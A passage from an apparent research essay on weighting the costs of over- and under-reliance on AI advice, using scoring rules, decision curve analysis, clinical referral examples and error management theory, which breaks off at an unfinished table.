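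The extra cost can come from institutions. Doctors sued for malpractice must show that they followed accepted practice, and a hiring manager can defend a bad hire more easily if every assessment was favourable. The extra cost can also come from psychology. In prospect theory, a standard account of how people choose under risk, people judge outcomes against a reference point and weigh losses more heavily than gains. If the recommendation sets the reference point and losses count twice as much as equal gains, the extra cost equals the ordinary cost of the error. In the referral example, D would then be 1. If the system had recommended a specialist, the extra cost of wrongly overruling it would be 4, and the doctor would accept advice to refer whenever it was more than 11% likely to be right, rather than 20%.

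Institutions also tend to punish one kind of disagreement with AI advice more than the other. A doctor who orders an unnecessary test may have to deal with an insurer but is unlikely to face a lawsuit. A judge who jails a harmless defendant may never face scrutiny, because nobody sees what the defendant would have done if released. Fear of liability should therefore mostly discourage people from overruling cautious advice. Doctors are more likely to fear overruling "no referral" in clinics that audit spending.

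McLaughlin and Spiess prove that a larger extra penalty for errors made against a recommendation leads people to follow recommendations more often. This raises the designer's expected loss because people's private information affects their decisions less. In some settings, any recommendation is worse than none. The effect is greatest in hard cases, since a doctor who is certain of the answer has no risk of the penalty. In a variant of the model, decision-makers are penalized for disagreeing even when they turn out to be right. If the clinic imposed a flat penalty of 4 units on every referral made against advice, the doctor would do at least as well by following advice they knew to be wrong.

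They suggest that the algorithm should reduce how often it gives the recommendation people find hard to overrule, say "don't know" in uncertain cases, or withhold borderline risk scores. Their results come from a mathematical model, but they cite experiments that fit it, such as ones in which people follow advice more when they see it before forming their own view. As an exception, they note that if the decision-maker's basic costs were wrong to begin with, deference could improve decisions by bringing them closer to what the designer wants.

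### Asking for a threshold

The simplest way to obtain a ratio is to ask people how likely the advice must be to be right before they would act on it. An answer of t implies a cost ratio of t to 1 − t. *Extensions to decision curve analysis* (Vickers, Cronin and colleagues, 2008) gives a medical example that matches the referral. If a man would have a biopsy (the removal of a tissue sample) when his risk of prostate cancer is 20% or more, but not below that, he considers a missed cancer four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. So he would follow advice to skip the biopsy only if it was more than 80% likely to be right.

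People rarely have such a number ready. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, describe an interview that works inward from extreme risks. Nobody would biopsy at a 1% risk and everybody would at 99%, so the interviewer asks about risks moving up from 2% and down from 98% until the doctor is unsure.

The method works worst where the stakes are highest, because a small change in a high threshold changes the cost ratio a lot. A threshold of 80% implies a ratio of 4 to 1 and 85% implies 5.7 to 1, which is a tolerable difference. But 95% implies 19 to 1, 98% implies 49 to 1 and 99% implies 99 to 1, and few people can tell whether they mean 98% or 99%.

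A threshold also combines facts with values, and the facts can change. Vickers and colleagues imagine a drug that reduces the risk of a heart attack by a tenth but gives 1% of patients a serious side effect. If the two events are equally harmful, treatment is worthwhile once the risk of a heart attack reaches 10%, because a tenth of 10% is 1%. If the drug reduced the risk by a fifth, the threshold would be 5%, even though the patient's values were the same. A clinic that asks how bad each harm is, rather than only for the threshold, can therefore recalculate the threshold when treatment improves without asking again.

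### Asking how many needless interventions are acceptable

Doctors often find it easier to think in counts. Vickers, Van Calster and Steyerberg (2016), in *Net benefit approaches to the evaluation of prediction models*, ask for the maximum number of men a urologist would biopsy to find one aggressive cancer. If the answer is ten, finding one cancer is worth nine needless biopsies, so the ratio is 9 to 1.

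This question supplies the weight in decision curve analysis, a method that Vickers and Elkin (2006) introduced in *Decision curve analysis* for judging whether a prediction model is useful in practice. Let N be the number of patients and t the probability of disease at which the doctor would intervene. Then

net benefit = (true positives / N) − (false positives / N) × t / (1 − t)

A true positive is a sick patient who gets the intervention, and a false positive is a healthy patient who gets it. The last factor converts needless interventions into an equivalent number of missed cases. At a threshold of 10% it is 1/9, so nine needless interventions count as much as one missed case.

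In the example from Vickers and colleagues, 25 of 100 men have an aggressive cancer. Doctors can biopsy all 100 men, or only the 72 with a high level of a blood marker. The second option finds 22 of the cancers and leads to 50 unnecessary biopsies. The table gives net benefit per 100 men. The 19 to 1 and 9 to 1 rows come from the paper, and the 4 to 1 row applies the same formula.

| Biopsies acceptable to find one cancer | Cost ratio (missed cancer to needless biopsy) | Biopsy every man | Biopsy only if the marker is high |
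|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 19 to 1 | 21.1 | 19.4 |
| 10 | 9 to 1 | 16.7 | 16.4 |
| 5 | 4 to 1 | 6.3 | 9.5 |

The marker helps a doctor who would do five biopsies to find a cancer and is slightly harmful for one who would do ten. A low marker can be treated as advice to skip the biopsy. Of the 28 men who receive this advice, 25 have no aggressive cancer, so it is right 89% of the time. That is above the 80% threshold implied by the first doctor's 4 to 1 ratio and below the 90% implied by the second doctor's 9 to 1.

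Net benefit ranks policies in the same order as total loss. At a cost ratio of 4 to 1, biopsying everyone has a loss of 75, all from needless biopsies. Using the marker has a loss of 62, with 50 from needless biopsies and 12 from the three missed cancers. The difference of 13 is four times the difference in net benefit, because net benefit is measured in cancers found and loss is measured in needless biopsies.

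Since people will disagree about the ratio, an analyst can repeat the calculation for many thresholds and plot the results as a decision curve, but somebody still has to decide which part of the curve matters. In the 2016 paper, a urologist justifies a range of 5% to 20%. A risk of 5% is about the average for a man of 70 and slightly above the 4% chance of infection from the biopsy itself, and the urologist can't imagine many patients refusing a biopsy at a risk above 20%. The 2008 paper, which considers any prostate cancer and not just the aggressive kind, suggests 10% to 40%. Using the marker is the best policy only at thresholds between about 11% and 31%. Biopsying every man is better below that range, and biopsying nobody is better above it. An analyst who used the 2016 range would therefore warn the doctors quickest to biopsy against the marker, while one who used the 2008 range would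 mainly warn those most reluctant to biopsy.

Vickers and colleagues say that patients should generally take part in decisions about their own care but need not help set the range, because the range already reflects differences between patients. In their example, the urologist accounts for these differences by imagining older patients and patients who dislike medical procedures. Imagining patients' preferences is a weak substitute for asking about them, particularly given how far the tuberculosis doctors' thresholds were from the calculated ones.

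Analysts can use the same kind of question to estimate the burden of using the system itself. An investigator might say that they would scan at most 30 men to find one aggressive cancer if the scan were perfect. The analyst then subtracts 1/30, or 0.033, from the net benefit of any model that requires the scan. For AI advice, the equivalent question is how many consultations with a perfect system would be worthwhile to prevent one error.

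Some people won't be able to answer any of these questions. Vickers and colleagues argue that if nobody can say whether a 40% risk is high or low, the estimate is useless for making a decision, so there is no point in evaluating the model by its effect on decisions. This is fair for a research study, but people in a clinic that already uses the system accept and reject advice every day, so they are applying some threshold even if they can't state it.

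### Inferring the ratio from past choices

An analyst could try to recover that threshold from records. If a clinician accepts advice only when it is more than 80% reliable, the cost ratio appears to be 4 to 1. This inference is valid only if the clinician knew how reliable the advice was and cared only about the patient. The four clinicians below all consider a missed illness four times as bad as a needless referral.

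| Clinician | Starts accepting at a true reliability of | Ratio an analyst would infer |
|---|---|---|
| Judges reliability accurately | 80% | 4 to 1 |
| Overestimates it by ten points | 70% | 2.3 to 1 |
| Underestimates it by ten points | 90% | 9 to 1 |
| Judges it accurately, but overruling the system counts double | 67% | 2 to 1 |

A clinician who trusts the system too much therefore looks like one who doesn't mind missing illnesses. Training on the inferred ratio would make the over-reliance worse, since a system tuned to 2.3 to 1 encourages the clinician to accept advice they would reject by their own values. An evaluation weighted by the same ratio would not reveal the problem, because it would repeat the mistake.

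The analyst can separate beliefs from preferences by asking clinicians, in the same cases, how likely they think the advice is to be right. Telling them the advice's true reliability also works if they believe it. The analyst should also remove any penalty for overruling the system, perhaps by collecting answers that no employer will see. Hypothetical cases make all of this easier, but people may choose differently when someone could be hurt.

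Past choices are still a useful check on what people say. If doctors in a clinic say the cost ratio is 9 to 1 but act as though it were 2 to 1, either they are mistaken about the system or something is making it hard for them to refuse its advice. The clinic should find out which before it sets the ratio.

### Deliberation among those affected

A clinic could instead bring together patients, doctors and people from the waiting list, show them what different ratios would mean and ask them to agree on one. A useful presentation would compare the yearly outcomes of different policies, such as 10 missed illnesses and 5 needless referrals against 4 missed illnesses and 25 needless referrals. Anyone who prefers the second policy is implicitly treating a missed illness as more than about 3.3 times as bad as a needless referral, since that policy adds 20 needless referrals to avoid 6 missed illnesses.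 Participants can also hear from people who have suffered each kind of error, which a survey question about percentages does not allow.

Participants may still disagree after discussion, so the group needs a way to combine their answers. If it uses the average, the result depends on whether it averages thresholds or cost ratios. Suppose three participants want thresholds of 50%, 80% and 95%. The average threshold is 75%, which implies a ratio of 3 to 1. But their ratios are 1, 4 and 19 to 1, which average 8 to 1 and imply a threshold of 89%. The median avoids this problem because it gives 80% and 4 to 1 either way. It also limits the influence of a participant who exaggerates.

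Deliberation takes time and money, confident speakers can dominate it, and the people who attend may differ from those who don't. Deliberation is probably worthwhile for a system that will advise on thousands of referrals, but not for one that recommends films.

### Value judgments inside technical work

Philosophers of science have debated since the middle of the last century whether experts can avoid these questions by sticking to the facts. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argues that they cannot. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it must be depends on how bad a mistake would be. We would demand more evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxin than that a batch of belt buckles is free of defects. Rudner's argument is the case for a cost-dependent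 acceptance threshold, applied to scientific claims.

Scientists can report probabilities and let others decide what to do. Rudner correctly replies that this still requires a judgment that the evidence is good enough, because a scientist who reports a probability has accepted the hypothesis that this is the probability. An evaluator who reports that advice is between 82% and 88% reliable has made such a judgment, but still leaves the reader to choose between cost ratios of 4 to 1 and 9 to 1.

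Inductive risk is the risk of being wrong when accepting or rejecting a hypothesis. In *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, Douglas (2000) argues that scientists take such risks long before they reach a conclusion. In animal studies of dioxins, a group of toxic chemicals, researchers choose how strict a test of statistical significance to use. A stricter test produces fewer false alarms but misses more real harms. Researchers also take such risks when they classify data and interpret results. Public officials never see most of these choices, so they cannot correct for them. Hicks, Magnus and Wright add that inductive risk affects any inference that could turn out to be wrong, not only formal hypothesis tests.

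The same thing happens when someone measures reliance on AI advice. Suppose the system advised "no referral" 100 times, and later examination showed that the advice was right 76 times and wrong 14 times. Specialists disagree about the other ten cases. If the evaluator counts the disputed cases as right, the advice is 86% reliable, and clinicians should accept it at a cost ratio of 4 to 1. If the evaluator counts them as wrong, the advice is 76% reliable and clinicians should reject it. Discarding them gives 84%, which also favours acceptance, but the evaluator may not notice that this was a choice.

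Analysts can deal with much of this by reporting results for a range of assumptions, as decision curves do for the ratio. A prostate cancer prediction study, *Development and external multicenter validation of a multimodal nomogram*, shows why a range is informative. Compared with a fixed rule, using the model at a threshold of 25% avoided 44 biopsies without missing more significant cancers, and at 30% it avoided 65 but missed six more. Moving from 25% to 30% therefore spares 2.5 men a needless biopsy for each additional cancer missed. That is a good trade for someone who considers a missed cancer twice as bad as a needless biopsy, but not for someone who considers it four times as bad. According to the study, its thresholds are not universal cutoffs.

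Using a range of cost ratios still requires a value judgment, because somebody chooses where the range begins and ends. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (Flores, Smith and colleagues, 2025) proposes averaging performance over a bounded range of conditions, which gives a single score but makes those bounds more important. Reporting a range does at least let readers see that judgment and reject it, which answers most of the objection for an evaluation. A developer is in a harder position, because a system that gives a clinician one recommendation, worded one way, has to behave as if some ratio, or some weighting of several, were correct.

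### What laws and company documents specify

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can stay aware of "automation bias", the tendency to rely too much on a system's output, and can disregard or override that output. Oversight must be in proportion to the risks, the system's autonomy and the context. The article has no matching provision for people who ignore correct advice.

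The Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity, which resembles an expected cost, but it does not set the relative weights of the two errors. Providers must reduce the remaining risk to a level judged acceptable, so in practice much of the weighing falls to the developer. The Act comes closest to setting a weight in its rule for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces at a distance. In most cases, two people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it. In effect, lawmakers decided that a false match is bad enough to justify two checks. The duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that an amendment moved them to December 2027 and August 2028.

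Developers' documents are also qualitative. OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how the company wants its models to behave, calls for more caution and more prominent expressions of uncertainty when wrong information could do real harm. The 2025 version ranks a confident right answer as best, followed by a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer.

A ranking of outcomes is compatible with almost any cost ratio. If a right answer is worth 1, no answer 0 and a wrong answer −x, every positive x gives the same ranking. But the model should answer when it is more than 20% sure if x is 0.25, and only when it is more than 80% sure if x is 4.

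Anthropic's constitution, the equivalent document for its Claude models, asks the model to weigh how likely, severe and reversible a harm would be, and it treats unhelpful caution as a cost in itself. It therefore recognises both columns of the table, unlike Article 14. It also accepts reliance that the person would endorse on reflection, which gives the user some say over the ratio. Apart from a short list of absolute prohibitions, it leaves the weighing to the model's judgment in each case.

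## Choosing whether to score the user's decision or the user's belief

Once a clinic has settled on a cost ratio of 4 to 1, an evaluator can apply it to the clinician's decision or to the clinician's belief. To score the decision, the evaluator records whether the clinician accepted the advice and looks up the loss in the cost table. To score the belief, the evaluator asks how likely the clinician thought the advice was to be right, and penalises answers that were too high or too low. A probability contains more information than a yes or no, but the most obvious way of including the costs in a belief score gives clinicians a lower loss for an inaccurate belief than for an accurate one.

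### Scoring the decision

The cost table scores decisions directly. Suppose the advice not to refer a patient is right 90% of the time, and clinicians accept it whenever they believe it is more than 80% likely to be right. Clinicians who put that likelihood at 81% or 99% all accept the advice, with an expected loss of 0.4 units per patient, while those who put it at 79% or 10% all reject it, with an expected loss of 0.9.

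A scoring rule is proper if people get the best expected score by reporting their true probability, and strictly proper if every other report does worse. Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues (2023) point out in *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* that the loss at a single threshold is proper but not strictly proper, because a false belief on the same side of the threshold as the accurate one scores just as well.

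Those errors become visible when the threshold moves. Suppose the advice is 85% reliable and the clinician believes it is 99% reliable. At 4 to 1 the clinician accepts, which is correct. For the patient afraid of a missed illness, whose threshold was 90%, the same belief leads the clinician to accept when a referral would be better. Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026), in *Every pooling rule has its world*, give a similar example with formulas that combine two sources' opinions. When one source reports 30% and the other 80%, the formulas produce answers from 55% to 86%. All of these lead to the same decision at a threshold of 50%, so counting correct decisions there cannot distinguish the formulas. At a threshold of 80%, someone using the lowest answer would reject and someone using the highest would accept.

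The decision loss also doesn't show why a user made a mistake. As with cost ratios inferred from past choices, a wrong rejection can come from a false belief about the system or from too strict a threshold, and better information about the system would help only with the false belief.

A belief score can miss bad decisions because people don't always act on what they believe. Clinicians could have perfect belief scores and still send sick patients home because they were too busy to write referrals. The decision loss is therefore the better measure of consequences, and a belief score is mainly useful for finding the causes of bad decisions.

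### Weighting a belief by the direction of the error

To score a belief, an evaluator can start with the squared error. If b is the user's belief, the penalty is (1 − b)² when the advice is right and b² when it is wrong. This is the Brier score, and it is strictly proper. A natural way to include the costs is to multiply the penalty by Co when the advice is wrong, since any trust in it was then too much, and by Cu when the advice is right. The result is a direction-weighted loss. If p is the true reliability, then

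expected loss = p × Cu × (1 − b)² + (1 − p) × Co × b²

The loss is lowest where its slope is zero, which happens when p × Cu × (1 − b) = (1 − p) × Co × b. Solving for b gives the belief that minimises the loss:

b = Cu × p / (Cu × p + Co × (1 − p))

If over-reliance costs 4, under-reliance costs 1, and the advice is right 90% of the time, the belief that minimizes the expected cost-weighted squared loss is 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.4), or 0.69. A clinician who correctly believes the advice is 90% likely to be right has an expected loss of 0.333, while one who believes it is 69% likely has an expected loss of 0.277.

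In terms of odds, the formula divides the odds that the advice is right by the cost ratio. For advice that is 90% reliable, odds of 9 to 1 become 9 to 4. The distortion is largest for advice that is two-thirds reliable, where the best-scoring belief is one-third. Replacing the squared error with another proper score does not help. Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015) show in *Forecaster's Dilemma* that if an evaluator multiplies a proper score by a weight that depends on the outcome, forecasters do best by multiplying their true probabilities by the same weights and rescaling them to add up to 1. The formula above is the two-outcome case, with weights Cu and Co.

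A clinician who adopts the lower belief and then applies the 80% threshold counts the costs twice.

| True reliability | Belief with the lowest direction-weighted loss | Choice at the 80% threshold | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.37 | Reject | 0 |
| 0.85 | 0.59 | Reject | 0.25 |
| 0.90 | 0.69 | Reject | 0.50 |
| 0.94 | 0.797 | Reject | 0.70 |
| 0.95 | 0.83 | Accept | 0 |
| 0.99 | 0.96 | Accept | 0 |

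The threshold requires odds of 4 to 1, but the weighting has already divided the odds by 4, so the true odds must reach 16 to 1. In effect, the clinician accepts only advice that is at least 94% reliable. At 90% reliability, rejecting the advice for 100 patients produces an expected loss of 90 units, compared with 40 for accepting it. Double counting squares the cost ratio, so the problem gets worse as the stakes rise. At a cost ratio of 9 to 1, the clinician would need odds of 81 to 1, or almost 99% reliability.

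When wrongly rejecting advice is worse than wrongly accepting it, double counting makes users too trusting. Suppose the system recommends a referral, and missing a needed referral is four times as bad as making an unnecessary one. The user should accept the recommendation if it is more than 20% likely to be right, but a user whose belief minimizes the direction-weighted loss would accept it if it were more than 6% likely to be right.

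Users could avoid the problem by applying a 50% threshold to the weighted belief, which at a cost ratio of 4 to 1 gives the same choices as applying 80% to the true reliability. This would count the costs only once, but the weighted belief would be useless for most other purposes. The clinician would tell a patient that the advice had a 69% chance of being right when the real figure was 90%. A colleague treating a frailer patient would need a different ratio and have to undo the old weighting before applying the new one.

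### Penalising the gap between trust and reliability

An evaluator might compare the user's level of trust with the system's reliability rather than with the outcome of a single case. If x is the trust level and R is the reliability, the penalty is Co × (x − R) when trust is too high and Cu × (R − x) when it is too low. If the user knows R exactly, setting x equal to R gives a loss of zero whatever the weights are. The weights can affect the best choice of x only when the user is uncertain about R.

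Raising x slightly adds Co times the increase if R turns out to be lower than x, and saves Cu times the increase if R turns out to be higher. The loss is lowest where these balance:

Co × P(R < x) = Cu × P(R > x)

This gives P(R < x) = Cu / (Co + Cu), which is 0.2 in the referral example. The best-scoring trust level is therefore the 20th percentile of the user's belief about the reliability. If the user considers every value between 0.6 and 1 equally likely, the 20th percentile is 0.68, while the mean is 0.8. Squaring the gaps before weighting them raises the best-scoring trust level to 0.73, which reduces the bias but does not remove it. With equal weights, as Lerch and colleagues note for forecasts in general, the best-scoring value is the mean if the gaps are squared and the median if they are not.

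For a single referral, the user should act on the mean, because the chance that the advice is right this time is the average of the possible reliabilities. In the example, the mean is at the threshold, so a user who goes by 0.68 and rejects loses nothing. But if the possible values run from 0.7 to 1, the mean is 0.85 and the user should accept. A user who goes by the 20th percentile, 0.76, would reject, with a regret of 0.25 per patient.

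This loss also penalises people for being new to a system. A newcomer and a clinician with years of experience may both think the advice is 85% reliable on average, but the newcomer is less certain and so does better by stating a lower trust level. An evaluator comparing their answers could mistake inexperience for distrust.

A low percentile can be the right answer when the question is what to do rather than what to believe. Suppose the clinic has to book next month's specialist appointments before it knows how many patients will need one, and an unused appointment costs four times as much as a missing one. The clinic should then book the 20th percentile of its demand forecast. The number it books is clearly a choice and not an estimate of demand, but a trust level can easily be mistaken for an estimate.

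### The forecaster's dilemma

Lerch and colleagues study an extreme case of weighting by outcome, in which people judge forecasts only after a disaster. Their examples include the 2009 earthquake in L'Aquila, Italy, which killed 309 people. A court convicted six scientists and a government official of involuntary manslaughter in 2012, and the Supreme Court acquitted the scientists in 2015. If the public examines forecasts only after an earthquake, someone who predicts one every day will look better than a careful seismologist. Lerch and colleagues call this the forecaster's dilemma.

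They demonstrate it with simulated data. One forecaster knows everything that can be known in advance, another knows only the long-run average, and an "extremist" always adds 2.5 to the best forecast, a large error for data with a standard deviation of 1.

| Forecaster | Average error, all cases | Average error, highest 5% of outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Best possible | 0.64 | 1.35 |
| Long-run average only | 0.80 | 2.04 |
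| Extremist | 2.51 | 1.16 |

Research on AI advice can run into the same problem. An evaluator who looks only at cases where the advice was wrong sets Cu to zero, which makes zero the best-scoring belief at every reliability below 100%. Users would then get a perfect score by distrusting everything. Studies that measure over-reliance but not under-reliance come close to doing this, although most of them score decisions instead of beliefs.

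An evaluator can safely select cases by what the user believed, for example by taking every case where clinicians said they were at least 90% sure the advice was right and checking how often it was. An accurate clinician passes this test, while an overconfident one fails it. The dilemma is also weaker when outcomes are easy to predict. In the simulations, the best forecaster scored best even among the extreme cases when outcomes had little randomness. Similarly, direction weighting barely changes the best-scoring belief when the advice's reliability is close to 0% or 100%.

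### Adding up costs over many thresholds

An evaluator can emphasise costs without rewarding false beliefs by weighting acceptance thresholds rather than outcomes. Each threshold represents a decision with its own cost ratio, and an accurate belief leads to the best choice in all of them. An accurate belief therefore also minimises the total loss across these decisions, whatever positive weights they are given. If the evaluator weights outcomes instead, an accurate belief no longer minimises the loss, because the weights change how much each outcome counts in the user's calculation, which has the same effect as changing its probability.

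Mark Schervish showed in 1989 that, apart from some technical exceptions, every proper score for a yes-or-no event is a sum of this kind. Dimitriadis and colleagues explain the result with a standard decision for each threshold t, in which accepting wrong advice has a loss of 2t and rejecting right advice has a loss of 2(1 − t). At t = 0.8 these losses are 1.6 and 0.4, which are the losses in the referral table multiplied by 0.4.

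The Brier score is the user's total loss over all thresholds, with every threshold weighted equally. A user with belief b that the advice is right accepts it at every threshold below b and rejects it at every threshold above b. If the advice is wrong, the total loss is the integral of 2t from 0 to b, which is b². If the advice is right, it is the integral of 2(1 − t) from b to 1, which is (1 − b)².

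A false belief raises the expected loss only at thresholds between the belief and the true reliability, because it changes the choice only there. The extra loss at each of these thresholds, called the regret, is twice the distance between the reliability and the threshold for these costs. For the Brier score, the regrets add up to the squared difference between belief and reliability.

Choosing a score therefore means choosing which decisions matter. Reid and Williamson (2009), in *Information, Divergence and Risk for Binary Experiments*, treat the weights as the most usable description of a score, since two scores with the same weights are identical. The Brier score weights all thresholds equally, so an evaluator who uses it for the referral gives half the weight to thresholds below 50%, where over-reliance is the less serious error, and only a fifth to thresholds of 80% or more.

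The logarithmic score, which penalises a user by the negative logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened, weights each threshold by 1/(t(1 − t)). A threshold of 99% gets about 25 times as much weight as one of 50%, and the total weight grows without limit towards 0% and 100%. A user who is certain and wrong even once has an infinite loss. The economist Reinhard Selten objected that this treats a mistaken probability of zero as "an unforgivable sin". The logarithmic score can also reverse the Brier score's ranking of forecasters. In solar flare forecasts that Dimitriadis and colleagues analyse, the Korean Space Weather Agency had a Brier score of 0.184 and Trinity College Dublin had 0.193, where lower is better. On the logarithmic score, the Korean forecasts had an infinite loss and the Dublin ones scored 0.587.

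Analysts usually avoid infinite losses by capping the probabilities, but the choice of cap is also a value judgment. In *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification*, Raghu, Pandey and Pandey (2026) scored a language model's stated probabilities of completing multi-step tasks. On one benchmark these clustered at 90%, 95% and 100%, and they did 5.66 units worse on the logarithmic score than giving the average success rate for every task would have. Adjusting the probabilities to match past success rates closed the gap but hardly changed a measure of how well they ranked the tasks. The cap kept probabilities at least one in a million away from 0 and 1, so each failure at 100% confidence received a loss of 13.8 units. With a cap of one in a thousand the loss would have been 6.9, so the gap would probably have been much smaller.

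If a clinic is sure about its ratio, it can put all the weight on the 80% threshold, which brings back the cost table and its insensitivity to other errors. A compromise is to spread the weight over a range, such as 70% to 90%. Flores and colleagues do something similar by clipping, which treats any probability outside a relevant range as if it were at the nearest edge. They argue that probabilities need to be accurate only where decisions could change. With a single 80% threshold, advice the clinician rates above 80% only needs to be more than 80% reliable, and advice rated below 80% only needs to be less than 80% reliable.

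Researchers disagree about whether weighted scores are worth the trouble. In most of the simulations that Lerch and colleagues report, the ordinary logarithmic score was at least as good at detecting which of two forecasts was better, even when extreme values were of interest. *Weighted scoring rules and hypothesis testing* (2016) replies that weighted scores are useful when only one region matters, because a forecast may be good there and poor elsewhere. This argument is convincing for AI advice, since a clinic that never acts on a probability below 70% has no reason to prefer a system because it distinguishes 10% advice from 40% advice. In a small study, though, the ordinary score may be better for testing whether two groups of users differ at all.

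### Stressing over-trust without rewarding false beliefs

An evaluator who worries more about over-trust can put more weight on high thresholds, where accepting wrong advice is the more serious error. A convenient choice is a beta weight, which at threshold t is proportional to t^(α − 1) × (1 − t)^(β − 1). Setting α and β both to 1 gives the Brier score, and any positive α and β give a strictly proper score.

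Raghu and colleagues recommend making α smaller than β to penalize overconfidence more heavily, but their formulas have the opposite effect. With their values of α = 2 and β = 4, the penalty is 1/60 for complete confidence in a task that fails and 1/30 for complete pessimism about a task that succeeds. Making α smaller shifts weight to low thresholds, which represent decisions where wrongly accepting does little harm. The ratio of the maximum penalty for overconfidence to the maximum penalty for underconfidence is α/β, so a ratio of 4 to 1 requires α to be four times β.

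With α = 4 and β = 1, and the whole score multiplied by 20 to match the units of the referral table, the loss is

4b⁵ if the advice is wrong, and 1 − 5b⁴ + 4b⁵ if it is right

The loss is 4 for complete trust in wrong advice and 1 for complete distrust of right advice, matching the cost table. For belief b and reliability p, the expected loss is 4b⁵ + p − 5pb⁴. Its slope is 20b³ × (b − p), which is negative when the belief is below the reliability and positive when it is above, so the expected loss is lowest when the belief equals the reliability. The next table compares this score with the others for advice that is 90% reliable. The columns use different units, so only comparisons within a column are meaningful.

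| Belief | Cost table at 80% | Direction-weighted | Brier | Beta-weighted (α = 4, β = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.69 | 0.90 | **0.277** | 0.134 | 0.506 |
| 0.79 | 0.90 | 0.289 | 0.102 | 0.378 |
| 0.90 (accurate) | **0.40** | 0.333 | **0.090** | **0.310** |
| 0.99 | **0.40** | 0.392 | 0.098 | 0.381 |

A beta weight does not penalize every point of over-trust four times as heavily as a point of under-trust. If the reliability is 80%, believing 90% adds 0.065 to the expected loss and believing 70% adds 0.040, a ratio of about 1.6. The two penalties are almost equal for very small errors, as they are under any proper score whose weight changes smoothly. A loss that penalizes a slight excess of trust four times as heavily as a slight shortfall, whatever the reliability, therefore rewards users for understating their beliefs.

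The evaluator also has to choose how widely to spread the weight across thresholds. With α = 4 and β = 1, the average threshold is 80%, but nearly a fifth of the weight falls above 95%, where over-reliance counts more than 19 times as much as under-reliance. With α = 40 and β = 10, the average is still 80%, but roughly nine-tenths of the weight lies between 70% and 90%. Flores and colleagues think few doctors could make sense of α and β, and prefer to ask for a lower and an upper bound on the threshold. Bounds are better for a clinic that has to explain its choice.

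Some recent scores combine a penalty on beliefs with a penalty on decisions. Ahmadian (2026), in *Minimal Superior Penalties*, describes a complaint about the Brier score, where lower is better. With three or more categories, a forecast that gives 51% to the wrong category and 49% to the right one can score better (0.520) than a forecast whose top choice was correct (0.653). Earlier work fixed this by adding a penalty whenever the top choice is wrong. Ahmadian calculates the smallest penalty that guarantees every correct choice a better score than every incorrect one, and finds that the earlier penalty was four times as large as necessary with three categories and about twice as large with twenty. The combined score stays strictly proper as long as ties follow a consistent rule. Larger penalties bring it closer to a simple count of errors.

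Adding the cost table to the Brier score also works for the referral, giving a loss that is strictly proper and depends on whether the clinician made the right choice. Guaranteeing that good choices always score better than bad ones would require adding at least 0.6 times the cost table. That guarantee is less attractive for advice, because a clinician may sensibly reject advice they think is 79% likely to be right and then find that it was right. In Ahmadian's experiments, larger penalties seemed to help select better classifiers on problems with ten categories, but the improvement was not distinguishable from noise. A clinic that wants to know both what its clinicians believe and what they do would probably learn more from reporting the two scores separately.

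### The same dispute in psychology

Psychologists have argued about whether evolution would have produced biased beliefs for the same reason that a direction-weighted loss does. Haselton and Buss (2000) propose in *Error Management Theory* that when false positives and false negatives were not equally harmful over evolutionary history, the mind evolved to err predictably toward the less harmful one. They use the theory to explain why men overestimate women's sexual interest and to predict that women underestimate men's commitment.

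McKay and Efferson (2010), in *The subtleties of error management*, object that accounts of error management theory are vague about what "bias" means, and that the biases may only be in behaviour. Efferson, McKay and Fehr (2020), in *The evolution of distorted beliefs vs. mistaken choices under asymmetric error costs*, illustrate the difference between biased behaviour and biased belief with a gamble that pays $10,000 with a probability of 1% and otherwise costs $1. Accepting the gamble loses 99 times out of 100 but gains about $99 on average, so a person can accept it without any false belief about the odds. Similarly, a walker who steps around a stick in case it is a snake may know that it is probably a stick. On this view, unequal costs are a reason to bias actions but not beliefs.

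A clinician with accurate beliefs and an 80% threshold makes the same choices as one who has adopted the direction-weighted belief and accepts anything above 50%, so choices alone can't distinguish them. *Avoiding costly mistakes in groups* describes a large literature in which people facing unequal costs become more likely to choose the safer option, which both explanations predict. To tell them apart, a researcher could make the two errors equally costly. The clinician with accurate beliefs would then start accepting advice that was more than 50% reliable, while the other would keep requiring 80%.

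Johnson (2013) defends error management theory and argues that humans would have needed to evolve biases to behave adaptively. That could be true of people who cannot take costs into account when they choose, since a distorted belief would then take the place of a decision threshold. Efferson and colleagues provide some evidence on how often this describes real people. In their model, unequal costs change behaviour by lowering how sure people need to be before they choose the safer option, and most of the effect appears as soon as the costs differ slightly. Biased learning also distorts beliefs, but unless the bias is strong, beliefs often still move towards the truth.

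In an experiment by Efferson and colleagues, participants made more low-stakes errors and fewer high-stakes ones. The researchers also tried to trigger a bias called hyperactive agency detection, a supposed tendency to see intentions behind events, and found no detectable effect on choices. This is weak evidence against biased beliefs in general, because the trigger may have failed. The effect of stakes on choices is better evidence that people can adjust how sure they need to be. Users have to make this adjustment themselves when an adviser reports accurate probabilities.

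## Pricing advice when stakes differ from case to case or are unknown

Users can adjust how sure they need to be only if they know how serious a mistake would be in each case. The clinic had one ratio of 4 to 1 for every referral, but people ask the same AI system about recipes, contracts and chest pain, and the stakes change with each question. The system often has no information about what the user will do with the answer.

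### A threshold for each case

Suppose a system is right 90% of the time about both baking times and drug doses, and a user believes this. Following a wrong baking time ruins a cake, and ignoring a right one means about as much trouble finding another recipe, so each error has a loss of 1 unit and the threshold for following the advice is 50%. For the dose, as in the nursing example, following wrong advice has a loss of 50 and ignoring right advice a loss of 1, so the threshold is 98%. The user should therefore bake the cake as advised but look up the dose, despite being equally confident in both answers.

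| Advice | Cost of accepting it when wrong | Cost of rejecting it when right | Threshold | Better choice at 90% | Regret of the other choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
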